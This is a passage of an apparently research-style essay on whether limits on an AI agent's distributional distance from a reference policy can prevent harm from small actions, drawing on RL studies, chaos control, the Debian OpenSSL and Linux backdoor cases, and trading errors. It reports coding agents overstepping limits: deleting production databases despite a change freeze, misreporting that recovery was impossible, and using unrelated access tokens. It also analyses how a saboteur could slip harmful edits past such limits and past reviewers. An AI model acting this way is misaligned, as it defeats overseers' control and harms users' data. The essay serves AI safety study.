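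*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a mitigation that works through the agent's beliefs about reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward possible. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has much to lose and becomes averse to novel schemes.

### A few tokens that redirect an answer

Models trained on mathematics show an effect similar to the teacher's early switch. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares a small base model, Qwen3-4B, with a version trained with reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from a US high-school competition, training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens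 and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", while the base model's openings varied. Forcing only this first word on the base model raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. The later substitutions mattered more, and it mattered which tokens were substituted. Using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, instead of sampling, brought accuracy to only 14.7%.

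These edits look small and add little distance per token, but the total is large. At each point of disagreement, the base model gave another token a higher probability, so the substituted token's probability was at most one half. Each substitution therefore adds at least 0.69 nats to the distance. An average answer of 6,217 tokens has about 250 substitutions, so its total distance is at least 170 nats. That is only about 0.03 nats per token, but more than eight times the silent teacher's larger budget.

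Other studies also find that changes are sparse, although the share depends on the method. *Sparse but Critical* includes a stronger model trained without a KL penalty. For that model, about 280 substitutions per answer, or 7.8% of tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to 44%. Even where the two models' predictions clearly differed, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Training mostly promoted tokens that were already likely under the base model, which helps explain why the edits look ordinary.

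The effect of replacing tokens depends on which ones are replaced. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team matched the trained model's accuracy by replacing about 10% of tokens, those that training had made much less likely. Other ways of choosing tokens required replacing up to 30%, and replacing them at random raised accuracy much more slowly. The team also found that training suffered if the model never sampled its least likely tokens. Part of the improvement therefore depends on choices that the starting model rarely makes, which count most against a KL limit.

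Sparse change seems to come from reinforcement learning itself, with or without a penalty. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that, on mathematics problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after training on example answers. On an instruction-following test, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283. These appear to be averages per token, in which case 0.084 would add up to 84 nats over a thousand tokens.

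All these studies concern improvements that the developers wanted, and the total distances involved are far beyond what a strict limit would allow.

### Whether developers still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty toward a predictive base model. Current practice depends on where the reward comes from. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Regularization*, a KL penalty was still the most popular safeguard against over-optimization in 2026 for training on human preferences. Recipes for training on problems with checkable answers often drop it, as do most recipes for tool-using agents. One reason, according to Lambert's lecture, is that checkable rewards are much harder to over-optimize than reward models.

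The methods that have replaced the penalty address a different problem, which is that the software that generates an agent's actions and the software that updates the agent can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work through a computer's command line, using a method that skips tokens where the estimated total variation between the two sets of probabilities is too large. Lambert reports that training became less stable when agents took more than ten turns, and that the problem was absent below five. The agent can still drift any distance from its starting point over many updates.

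Some recent recipes still include a penalty. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) used a KL coefficient of 0.1 in almost all its applications. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, reports that without a penalty, a small model's outputs lost most of their variety within 40 training steps, and its accuracy soon stopped improving. A light penalty early in training prevented this. The researchers reduced the penalty after step 40 and removed it after step 80, so its purpose was to help the model keep learning, and it didn't hold the finished model near its reference.

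Developers have reasons to measure the distance even when they don't limit it. Lambert notes that a very large KL divergence during training usually means there is a bug or the model is broken. In experiments that Lambert's chapter describes, the divergence also predicted how much of its earlier skills a model forgot, with an R² of 0.96. But forgetting is a loss of average performance, so predicting it well is little evidence that the divergence also predicts rare failures.

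## Chaotic systems steered by small pushes

The insulin agent and the silent teacher learned by practice, but the objection depends on an agent that can choose a small action because of its later effects. Chaotic physical systems are a good test of whether this is possible, because tiny differences in them have large effects and researchers can write down their equations.

### Sensitivity and steerability

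In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a simple model of air that rises when heated. Viswanath (2004), in *The fractal property of the Lorenz attractor*, gives its three equations and the usual parameter values:

- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = 28x − xz − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The point (x, y, z) traces a shape like a butterfly's wings, looping around one wing and then crossing to the other at irregular intervals. Two points that start close together separate exponentially, at an average rate of about 0.906 per unit of time, according to the online tutorial *Lorenz attractor* (2024). A gap of one millionth therefore grows to about 1 in about 15 time units (ln(1,000,000)/0.906), or about 20 loops. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends a forecast by only 2.5 time units, or about three loops.

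This is sensitivity, which means that a small change affects the outcome. A system is steerable if someone can also choose how the change affects the outcome. An even simpler chaotic system shows the difference. It starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at each step and drops any whole-number part. Suppose a disaster happens if the number is at least one half after 19 steps. Whether it happens depends only on the 20th binary digit of the starting number, and flipping that digit changes the starting number by about one millionth.

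An agent that can read this digit can cause or prevent the disaster every time with a push of one millionth. An agent that can't read it can still reverse the outcome every time by adding a millionth, but the disaster stays 50% likely. An agent that guesses the digit correctly 60% of the time can make the disaster 60% likely. The system is equally sensitive in all three cases, and only the agent's knowledge differs.

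Similarly, Lorenz (1972) noted in *Predictability*, the talk that popularized the butterfly effect, that if a butterfly's flap can set off a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. He proposed that tiny disturbances leave the frequency of tornadoes unchanged and at most alter the order in which weather events occur.

### Waiting for the right moment

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to steer a chaotic system with small adjustments to one parameter, without knowing its equations. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating orbits, all unstable, so the system passes near them but never stays. The method holds it on one of them:

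1. Record the system's position each time it crosses a chosen surface. An orbit that repeats after one loop always crosses at the same point.
2. Find several repeating orbits and pick the one with the best performance.
3. Measure how small departures from its crossing point behave. In one direction they shrink with each loop, and in another they grow by some factor λ. Measure also how far the crossing point moves, per unit of change in the parameter, along the growing direction. Call this g.
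4. Leave the system alone until it happens to pass close to the point.
5. Adjust the parameter so that the next crossing has no departure in the growing direction. The system's own motion then carries it toward the orbit.
6. Correct again whenever noise or measurement error pushes it away.

If the departure in the growing direction is u, a parameter change of p makes the next departure gp + λ(u − gp). Setting this to zero gives p = λu/((λ − 1)g). With λ = 3, g = 1 and a departure of 0.001, the adjustment is 0.0015. Correcting early keeps the pushes small, because an uncorrected departure of 0.001 would grow to about 2.2 in seven loops.

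The method requires a wait before control begins, and halving the largest allowed adjustment more than doubles the average wait. It also only selects from orbits that the system already visits briefly. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) shortened the wait by using the system's sensitivity to direct it quickly to a chosen target, and their procedure worked even with noise.

### Control simulations

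In weather control, the controller never knows the exact state of the atmosphere. *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) tested control under this limitation. One simulation of the Lorenz system stood in for nature. The controller received only noisy measurements of it, every 0.08 time units, and tried to keep it on one wing of the attractor.

After each measurement, the controller ran three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current state. If any forecast crossed to the other wing, the controller gave the system seven small pushes before the next measurement. It chose their direction using the difference between a forecast that crossed and one that didn't. The table shows the results for forecasts about four loops long, with 40 runs of about 107 loops for each setting.

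| Size of each push | Relative to the system's movement in one step | Runs that stayed on one wing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3% | 5% |
| 0.03 | 5% | 97.5% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 124% | 52.5% |

Pushes in random directions were ineffective. Larger pushes often did worse than small ones, and forecasts shorter than about 2.5 loops rarely worked. The controller's estimate of the state was off by 0.32 on average, six times the size of a 0.05 push. An error that large need not prevent the controller from aiming, because seven such pushes can add up to 0.35 and it could correct its aim after every measurement.

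In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used a model with 40 variables, which represent weather at points around a circle of latitude. They tried to prevent extreme values that normally occur about twice a year. Their pushes ranged from under 2% to 17% of the model's movement in one step. Even the weakest combination of small pushes and short forecasts prevented over 40% of extremes. With forecasts of at least four days, pushes in the upper half of the range prevented close to 100%.

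Those pushes acted on all 40 variables at once. When Sun and colleagues pushed only the variable with the forecast extreme, the success rate fell to a little over 60%, and when they pushed one variable chosen at random, it fell to about 20%. In *Bottom–up approach for mitigating extreme events with limited intervention options*, Mitsui, Kotsuki and colleagues (2025) tested every possible location in forecasts and used the best one. This raised the success rate to 94% with one location at a time and 99.4% with two, though pushing one location took more total effort than Sun and colleagues' method.

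*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to a realistic simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, the controller chose where to remove water vapor near the sea surface. The storm weakened in five of six settings, all but the one that allowed the fewest changes. Removing vapor was most effective about 250 km from the storm's center.

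These changes were small only compared with the storm. Each could cover less than 1,000 square kilometers, but removing that much vapor would mean cutting evaporation there by 25% to 50%, which would be easy to distinguish from ordinary activity. Sawada and colleagues also didn't measure how often the method succeeds.

### The distance from random pushes

Suppose a reference policy makes pushes as small as Miyoshi and Sun's, but in random directions. The Lorenz system normally changes wings about every 2.3 loops. If the changes came at random at that rate, a run of 107 loops would have none with probability about e^−46. An agent that avoids every change in 97.5% of runs must therefore be at least about 45 nats from the reference over a whole run. Each run has 1,000 rounds of measurement, so the average could be as little as 0.045 nats per round, and the agent might be hard to tell from the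 reference in any one round.

Deciding a single event takes much less distributional distance. If the system is about equally likely to cross or stay, making either outcome certain requires a distance of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A limit on total distance would stop an agent from holding a chaotic system in an improbable state for long, but not from deciding one event that could easily go either way. The objection is therefore strongest where the reference itself often comes close to disaster.

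### What limits the steering

In all the weather-like simulations, the controller had a large advantage because its forecasts used the same equations as the system it was steering. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't work if the model fails to predict extremes, and Mitsui and colleagues have yet to test theirs with an imperfect model. The published success rates are therefore closer to upper limits than to predictions of how well the methods would work on real weather.

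Small errors in a model can greatly weaken control of a chaotic system. *A New Route to Chaos through the Geometric Composition of Non-Normal Amplification* (2026) tests a controller on a simple chaotic system whose true parameter differs slightly from the controller's value. Control held in all 848 runs, though the parameter varied by less than 0.02%. When the two values matched, small deviations shrank at an average rate of 0.34 per step. At the worst tested value, only 0.004% away, the rate was 0.00005, so control barely held. A model can also reproduce a system's long-run statistics and still be useless for steering it. Such agreement can't certify a controller, according to *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026).

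Poorer measurements reduced success in some experiments but not all. When Mitsui and colleagues' controller could observe only half the locations, its success with one push at a time fell by up to 26%. Sun and colleagues also had less success with daily measurements than with six-hourly ones. But Miyoshi and Sun's controller succeeded in all 40 runs with pushes of 0.03 to 0.1 when it measured only x, although its estimates were nearly three times less accurate. This is probably because the less certain forecasts spread out more, so at least one showed early that a crossing was coming. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) reports that Miyoshi and Sun's method needs this spread to work.

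Real weather can be predicted only a short time ahead. Lorenz estimated in 1972 that small errors in large-scale patterns double in about three days, while errors in the position of individual clouds double within hours and then spread to the larger patterns. Halving the errors in fine detail would therefore extend a forecast by hours at most. A butterfly's flap might affect a tornado weeks later, but nobody could predict the effect well enough to choose the flap for that purpose.

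Steering also requires repeated correction, because disturbances keep arriving from outside the controlled area. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, estimates how long a controller can keep a region close to a desired state:

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln[(γ + λ) × E_in / (b × E_out)]

Here λ is the rate at which deviations grow outside the region, γ is the rate at which the controller shrinks them inside, and b is the strength of the outside influence. E_in and E_out are the initial deviations inside and outside. Because of the logarithm, large improvements add little time. If deviations double every 2.1 days, as in the 40-variable model, making the outside influence ten times weaker adds only a week. In Sawada's simulations, control of a small region always failed eventually, even with equipment that could have controlled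 the whole system if installed everywhere.

### An agent against a guard

People who protect a system can also use its sensitivity. In the doubling example, the decisive digit moves from the 20th place to the tenth after ten steps. A guard can then read it with instruments a thousand times coarser than the agent's and reverse the agent's choice with a push of about 0.001, which is a thousand times larger than the agent's push but still small.

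*Partial control of chaos* (2018) gives a more general method of defense. In a version of the Lorenz system that would otherwise end up in an unwanted state, corrections of at most 0.055 were enough to withstand disturbances of up to 0.080. The method works against any disturbances within the bound, so it would also work against ones an adversary chose. But the guard must have a good model of the system and act at every step.

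An agent can therefore steer a chaotic system with small pushes only if it predicts the system better than the guards do or they can't respond in time. This protection is limited because many systems have no guard who watches closely enough, and a guard has to know which outcome to prevent.

### Whether unforeseen effects average out

An agent's actions also have effects that it can't foresee. If these effects averaged out, as the blind push did in the doubling example, Carey's worst case, where departures from the reference line up with hidden losses, would be much less worrying.

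Sun and colleagues tested this directly by replacing their chosen pushes with random ones, and the model's values had the same distribution as with no pushes. The random pushes must have changed when and where extremes occurred, but not how common they were. Miyoshi and Sun's results agree for small pushes. When their controller reacted to false alarms with pushes of up to 0.2, leaving those pushes out made little difference to its success.

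There are at least three exceptions. One is a system that someone is already holding in a good but unstable state. Random pushes can only make its state worse. In Ott and colleagues' simulations, noise occasionally threw a controlled system back into chaos. Likewise, at push sizes above 0.2, Miyoshi and Sun's controller did better without the pushes that weren't needed or didn't work.

Pushes that tend to go the same way are another exception, as with the insulin agent's slightly low doses.

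The third exception is a system whose long-run behavior depends on its history. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) studies a model of this kind. An unforeseen push could move such a system permanently into a worse pattern, with no later push to cancel it. The push could just as easily have moved it into a better one, so an agent that can't tell which will happen still doesn't raise the expected harm. But the effects average out only across possible histories, and people live through just one, in which the harm may be permanent.

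Unforeseen effects are also a problem for impact measures, since almost any action eventually rearranges the weather.

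## Single-line changes and single commands in software

Software can be as sensitive to small changes as the weather, but it is much easier to predict. Deleting one line can weaken every copy of a program, and a developer who understands the code can work out the effect in advance. An agent aiming for such an outcome would not need forecasts or repeated corrections. Whether a distance-based bound would stop it depends on how often a competent developer would make the same change in the same situation.

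### Two lines in Debian's encryption software

Encryption keys are secure only if nobody can guess the random numbers behind them. OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption, makes these numbers by mixing unpredictable data into a pool. In September 2006, Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, broke this process by disabling two lines of code. Russ Cox reconstructs how it happened in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (2008).

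OpenSSL's developers had deliberately let leftover memory contents into the pool, reasoning that extra data would do no harm. This triggered warnings in Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors, and a Debian user reported them in April 2006 (Edge, 2008, *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*). Debian's maintainer traced the warnings to two nearly identical lines that added data to the pool. OpenSSL already had a setting that switched off one of them for use with a similar tool, so the other looked unnecessary too.

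The maintainer wasn't sure of the effect and asked on OpenSSL's mailing list about removing both lines. Someone who appeared to be an OpenSSL developer favored removal if it helped with debugging, and a second person agreed. But one of the lines added outside data to the pool. Without it, almost nothing varied except the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program. Debian computers could now make only 32,767 different login keys of a given type and size. If all were equally likely, a group of about 215 keys would probably contain a duplicate.

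Nobody noticed the problem for almost two years. The output on any one computer still looked random, and Russ Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have found the problem. *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), Debian's official advisory, credits the discovery to Luciano Bello. Bello reportedly found the problem by accident, after generating many prime numbers and getting duplicates.

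The change looked small, and its distance was probably small too. Suppose the reference is a competent maintainer who sees the same warnings, the same two similar lines and the same encouraging replies. If one in three such maintainers would have disabled both lines, an agent that always does so adds 1.1 nats. If the reference is instead someone who understood the generator, the probability might be one in 10,000 and the distance 9.2 nats. Both probabilities are guesses, but a saboteur who understood the code could have exploited the difference between them by proposing the same deletion for the same stated reason. A limit measured from ordinary maintainers would probably have allowed it.

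### An unapproved edit to Linux

In 2003 the developers of Linux kept the master copy of their source code in a system called BitKeeper, where each change needed approval. They kept an automatic duplicate in another system, CVS, for people who disliked BitKeeper. That November, someone broke into the server that held the duplicate and added two lines of code. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) explains that the lines looked like a routine check for invalid requests, but one missing character let a program gain complete control of the computer by making a particular invalid request.

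The attempt failed quickly. One of the false entries in the file's history is dated November 4, and Larry McVoy, whose company ran BitKeeper, reported the problem the next day. According to his report, *BK2CVS problem* (McVoy, 2003), the company checked files after each transfer to the duplicate, and this check caught the altered file. The added lines also lacked the usual link to an approved change. CNCF TAG Security's *Linux Kernel CVS Repository Hack* notes that the impact was low because the lines never reached the master copy. Nobody has established who added them.

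Leaving out that character is a common mistake. If programmers make it once in 1,000 such lines, an agent that always makes it adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence. The rest of the edit was far less likely, because the altered function lets one program wait for another and, as InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) points out, has no reason to deal with a user's identity. Developers also had no reason to write directly to the duplicate. If the reference policy never writes to it directly, the KL divergence is infinite, however short the edit is.

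The transfer check would have flagged any difference from the approved version, even a harmless one, so it didn't depend on anyone finding the code suspicious. But it would have missed the same two lines if a reviewer had approved them for the master copy. Debian's maintainer had proposed the deletion openly, and the people who replied had agreed, so there was no similar irregularity to detect.

### The same command on a test system and a live one

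In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live production database of SaaStr, a business community. The user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without permission. The agent then told him that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025).

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt this incident offline to test its reported cause, a database shared between development work and the live site. In their version, a user asks an agent to fix a broken search function. The tests use the production database, a fact mentioned in a project file, and they begin by recreating one of its tables. An agent that runs the tests to check its fix therefore wipes 1,206 live records. Current models did so in about half of the sessions. In all 15 control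 sessions, where the tests used a temporary database, the live records survived.

Good developers run the tests after a fix. If the reference does so 95% of the time, an agent that always does so adds only 0.05 nats to the distance, whichever database the tests use. A limit on distance would help only if the reference avoided the command because the tests use a shared database.

A case from February 2026 shows even more clearly how one command can be routine or ruinous. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes the loss of the database behind DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses. Grigorev managed the site's cloud servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. The loss happened in five steps:

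1. Grigorev asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a new website to the existing setup. The state file was on an old computer, so Terraform treated the live infrastructure as missing and began creating duplicates.
2. Grigorev stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live site.
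4. The agent proposed finishing the cleanup with Terraform's "destroy" command, which removes everything in the state file. This seemed logical to Grigorev, who let it run.
5. The command removed the live servers, a database with two and a half years of coursework, and the automatic backups.

With the newer state file, the same command would have removed only the duplicates. Suppose competent engineers would use it in 30% of such cleanups if the file listed only duplicates, but once in 10,000 if they knew it listed the live site. An agent that always uses it is 1.2 nats from the engineers in the first case and 9.2 nats from those in the second. The 1.2-nat figure is probably more realistic for a human reference, because Grigorev, who teaches Terraform according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, was following the agent's work and didn't notice which file was loaded.

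A single request can also look ordinary when the steps before it do not. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing routine work on a test system when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, found an access token in an unrelated file, and sent one deletion request to the hosting company, Railway. Nine seconds later, the live data and the backups on the same volume were gone.

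Abdelwahab writes in Railway's post-mortem, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company's systems handled the request as they would one from a routine deployment script. Suppose one engineer in 100 would use a token from an unrelated file, and one in 1,000 of those would then delete a volume without asking. An agent that always did both would be 11.5 nats from such engineers. A strict limit on this distance over the whole episode could have stopped the agent, even though the final request looked routine to Railway's systems.

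### What the reference knows

A language model used as the reference normally sees the same text as the agent. If nothing in that text shows that a database is live, the reference is as likely as the agent to delete it.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the available information matters. For each of five models, they took the 7 to 11 rebuilt incidents that the model had repeated most reliably, changed one thing at a time and reran them. In the Replit case, for example, the fullest warning stated that the tests would drop the production database. The table gives the range across the five models.

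| Change to the incident | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Irrelevant note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note naming the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note naming the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |
| User repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A safe method is available | 67% to 100% |
| The task names the safe method | 17% to 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, causing harm in 1 of 40 sessions after the fullest warning. If these sessions count as a single situation, an agent that always took the harmful step would be less than 0.2 nats from the unwarned model and about 3.7 nats from the warned one. A designer could calculate the reference's probabilities with the warning included, even if the agent never saw it. This would require knowing about the hazard, and a designer who knew about it could instead give the tests a separate database.

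Most of the harmful steps were also typical of the models that took them. Wang and colleagues cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose its next step again several times. Only 14 sessions had a harmful step that the model mostly didn't repeat. If a model takes a step three times in five, an agent that always takes it adds 0.5 nats to its distance from the model's usual behavior. A limit on that distance would therefore do little to prevent most of these failures.

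But results varied widely between incidents. Across all 108 rebuilds, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Wang and colleagues also tested two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Claude Code, on ten of the rebuilds. Both products asked for permission in the Replit case, and neither repeated the Terraform deletion in three sessions. Both did, though, repeat another incident every time, in which an agent copies placeholders for files stored in iCloud as if they were the files and then deletes the originals.

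The Terraform result doesn't show that the original deletion was very unlikely. Reports rarely include the conversation that led to a harmful command, so the researchers had to guess what was said. Even with no harm in 15 sessions, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 20%.

### Base rates and famous failures

Most small changes do no harm. *Toward Understanding the Rhetoric of Small Source Code Changes* (Purushothaman and Perry, 2005) found that, in the history of a large telephone switching system, a one-line change had less than a 4% chance of introducing a fault. An agent's distribution over changes would therefore have to be at least 3.2 nats from that of the system's developers to make a fault certain in a typical one-line change. Making a particular disastrous fault certain would usually require a much larger distance, since few faults are disasters.

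Even with an average of 4%, mistakes can be likely in some places, such as the two similar lines in OpenSSL or the code where early coding models often reproduced one-statement bugs in Jesse and colleagues' tests.

Most available figures on how often coding agents overstep come from tests designed to provoke it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four products 500 harmless-sounding tasks, each containing a trap. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains both trash and the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI went beyond what the user had authorized in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, exceeded its authorization in 0.2% to 4.5%. On one set of matched tasks, removing a statement of what the user had authorized raised Claude Code's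 rate from zero to 17.1%. These results show that behavior depends strongly on the instructions, but they don't measure how often agents do damage in ordinary work.

Incident catalogs have a different weakness. They leave out everything that went well, so their counts don't give a failure rate. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collects 547 confirmed failures from public bug reports and finds that the most consequential arose during ordinary tasks, without any misuse. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 487 events and separates real harm from demonstrations by researchers. If agents ran a billion commands a year and one in ten million destroyed something valuable, there would be 100 disasters a year, even though each command would be very safe. An agent that caused such a disaster with every command would be about 16 nats from that record.

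Publicity also skews the record of these incidents. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same kind of request, but that loss attracted far less attention. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

Some famous cases may also have been blamed on the wrong cause. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covers a Swedish case, but according to Wang and colleagues, the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error. The Decoder cites a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 by deleting and recreating an environment. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, an Amazon spokesperson disputes this and blames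 access controls that a user had misconfigured.

For deliberate sabotage, the bias may be in the opposite direction. The Linux attempt is famous because it failed. A successful edit that nobody has found, or that still looks like an honest mistake, would not appear in any list of attacks.

### Judging the change or limiting the damage

Reviewers can stop a change only if something about it looks wrong to them. Grigorev noticed the first problem because Terraform was creating far too many resources, but he did not suspect the "destroy" command. OpenSSL's developers probably answered the Debian maintainer without checking which lines the question was about. Russ Cox thinks a proper review, with the old and new code side by side, would likely have exposed the mistake.

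Requiring approval can work well if the person approving is strict. Wang and colleagues simulated a user who approved only actions that the task had asked for, and none of the five models caused harm in 27 sessions each. But strict approval also got in the way of useful work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with it, compared with 94 of 234 without any defense. Real users may be more lenient than the simulated one, as Grigorev was.

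Restricting access can protect data even when a command looks ordinary. After the SaaStr deletion, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. Grigorev could have set up a similar separation for an extra $5 to $10 a month, as Claude had recommended. PocketOS's agent could delete the volume only because a token created for managing web addresses also gave access to everything else in the account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but its setup process didn't make that option obvious.

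Delays and backups limit the damage after a mistake. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so users could undo them, but requests sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to those requests, so users can undo those deletions too, whether or not anyone finds them suspicious. Railway also recovered PocketOS's data. After 24 hours, Amazon's support staff restored Grigorev's database from a backup that Grigorev couldn't see. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control and checks daily that one of them can be restored.

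These protections still depend on someone having anticipated the kind of loss that occurs. PocketOS had backups, but they were on the volume that the agent deleted. A later Railway customer accidentally erased data with a command inside the database and asked for the same rescue. Railway replied in the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that its safeguards for deleted volumes didn't apply. Antipov (2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

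Staged release, in which a company installs a change on a few machines before the rest, has a similar limitation. Debian's flaw would have gone unnoticed in a trial on a handful of computers because each one's output looked random. A trial on a few hundred computers could have revealed it only if someone had compared the computers' keys.

Undoing a change also doesn't undo all its effects. Debian's corrected software left in place the weak keys people had already made, so administrators had to search for them, and an alert from CERT, a computer security organization, recommended a tool for this. Restoring old code or data helps even less once a program has acted on the outside world, as when a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders to the stock market.

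## Trading errors and false news in financial markets

### The server that missed an update

On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, gives the details. The servers ran a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The error had been building for years:

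1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of this program called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg had a counter that told it to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg afterward.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed code for a new type of trade on the New York Stock Exchange. To mark these orders, it reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. The new code should have replaced Power Peg, but the eighth server kept the old version.
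4. On August 1, flagged orders reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders.

Only 212 customer orders went through the faulty code, but in about 45 minutes they produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of stock it didn't own. Knight's shares lost three quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Getco, a rival that helped rescue Knight, later merged with it.

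The technician's mistake was small both as an action and in distributional distance. If technicians skip a server in one out of 100 such installations, an agent that always skips one adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence. A second technician who caught nine out of ten such mistakes would have raised this to 6.9 nats, but Knight didn't require a second check.

The stream of orders, by contrast, was far from normal. Each trade was an ordinary size, about 100 shares on average, but there were nearly 1,500 per second and about 19,000 for each customer order. A working router stops sending orders once it has filled the customer's order, so it gives the extra orders zero probability, and the KL divergence from it is infinite. Even if a working router sent a needless order half the time, 4 million in a row would add about 2.8 million nats.

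These two figures don't contradict the guarantee that outcomes differ no more than actions do. If the reference is a technician who skips a server 1% of the time, then the reference also causes the flood of orders 1% of the time. Limiting the technician's distance from that reference would therefore have done little to prevent the flood. Almost any limit on the router's distance would have stopped the trading within seconds. A much simpler check, comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, would have done the same, but Knight didn't have one.

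Someone who knew about the missing counter could have predicted the endless orders from the code, without forecasting the market. Knight's staff did not understand the problem even while it was happening. Before the market opened, an internal system sent out 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, and nobody acted on them. During the trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which switched on Power Peg there too.

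Knight's trading error did about as much damage to the firm as deliberate sabotage could have, but it did not crash the market. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half of the volume. Other traders got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, depending on which side of the trade they were on, but Knight bore most of the lasting loss.

### A false report from the White House

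On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted a false 12-word message that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US stocks fell without the hackers needing to place an order. The message appeared at 1:07 p.m., according to the California broadcaster KQED, which cites a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost $136.5 billion in value. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) puts the drop in the Dow Jones index at about 143 points, or 1%.

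AP announced at 1:12 p.m. that the report was false, and stocks quickly recovered (Associated Press, 2013). Oil prices and the yield on US government bonds also dipped briefly. The $136.5 billion loss was on paper and lasted a few minutes. People who sold at the bottom did lose money to those who bought from them.

AP's journalists would have written much the same words if the attack had been real. As with the commands that deleted live databases, the text was ordinary and only the circumstances were unusual. A limit on distance would have blocked the message only if the reference had the information that AP's reporters had. If such a reference posted it once in a million messages, an agent that always posted it would add 13.8 nats to the distance.

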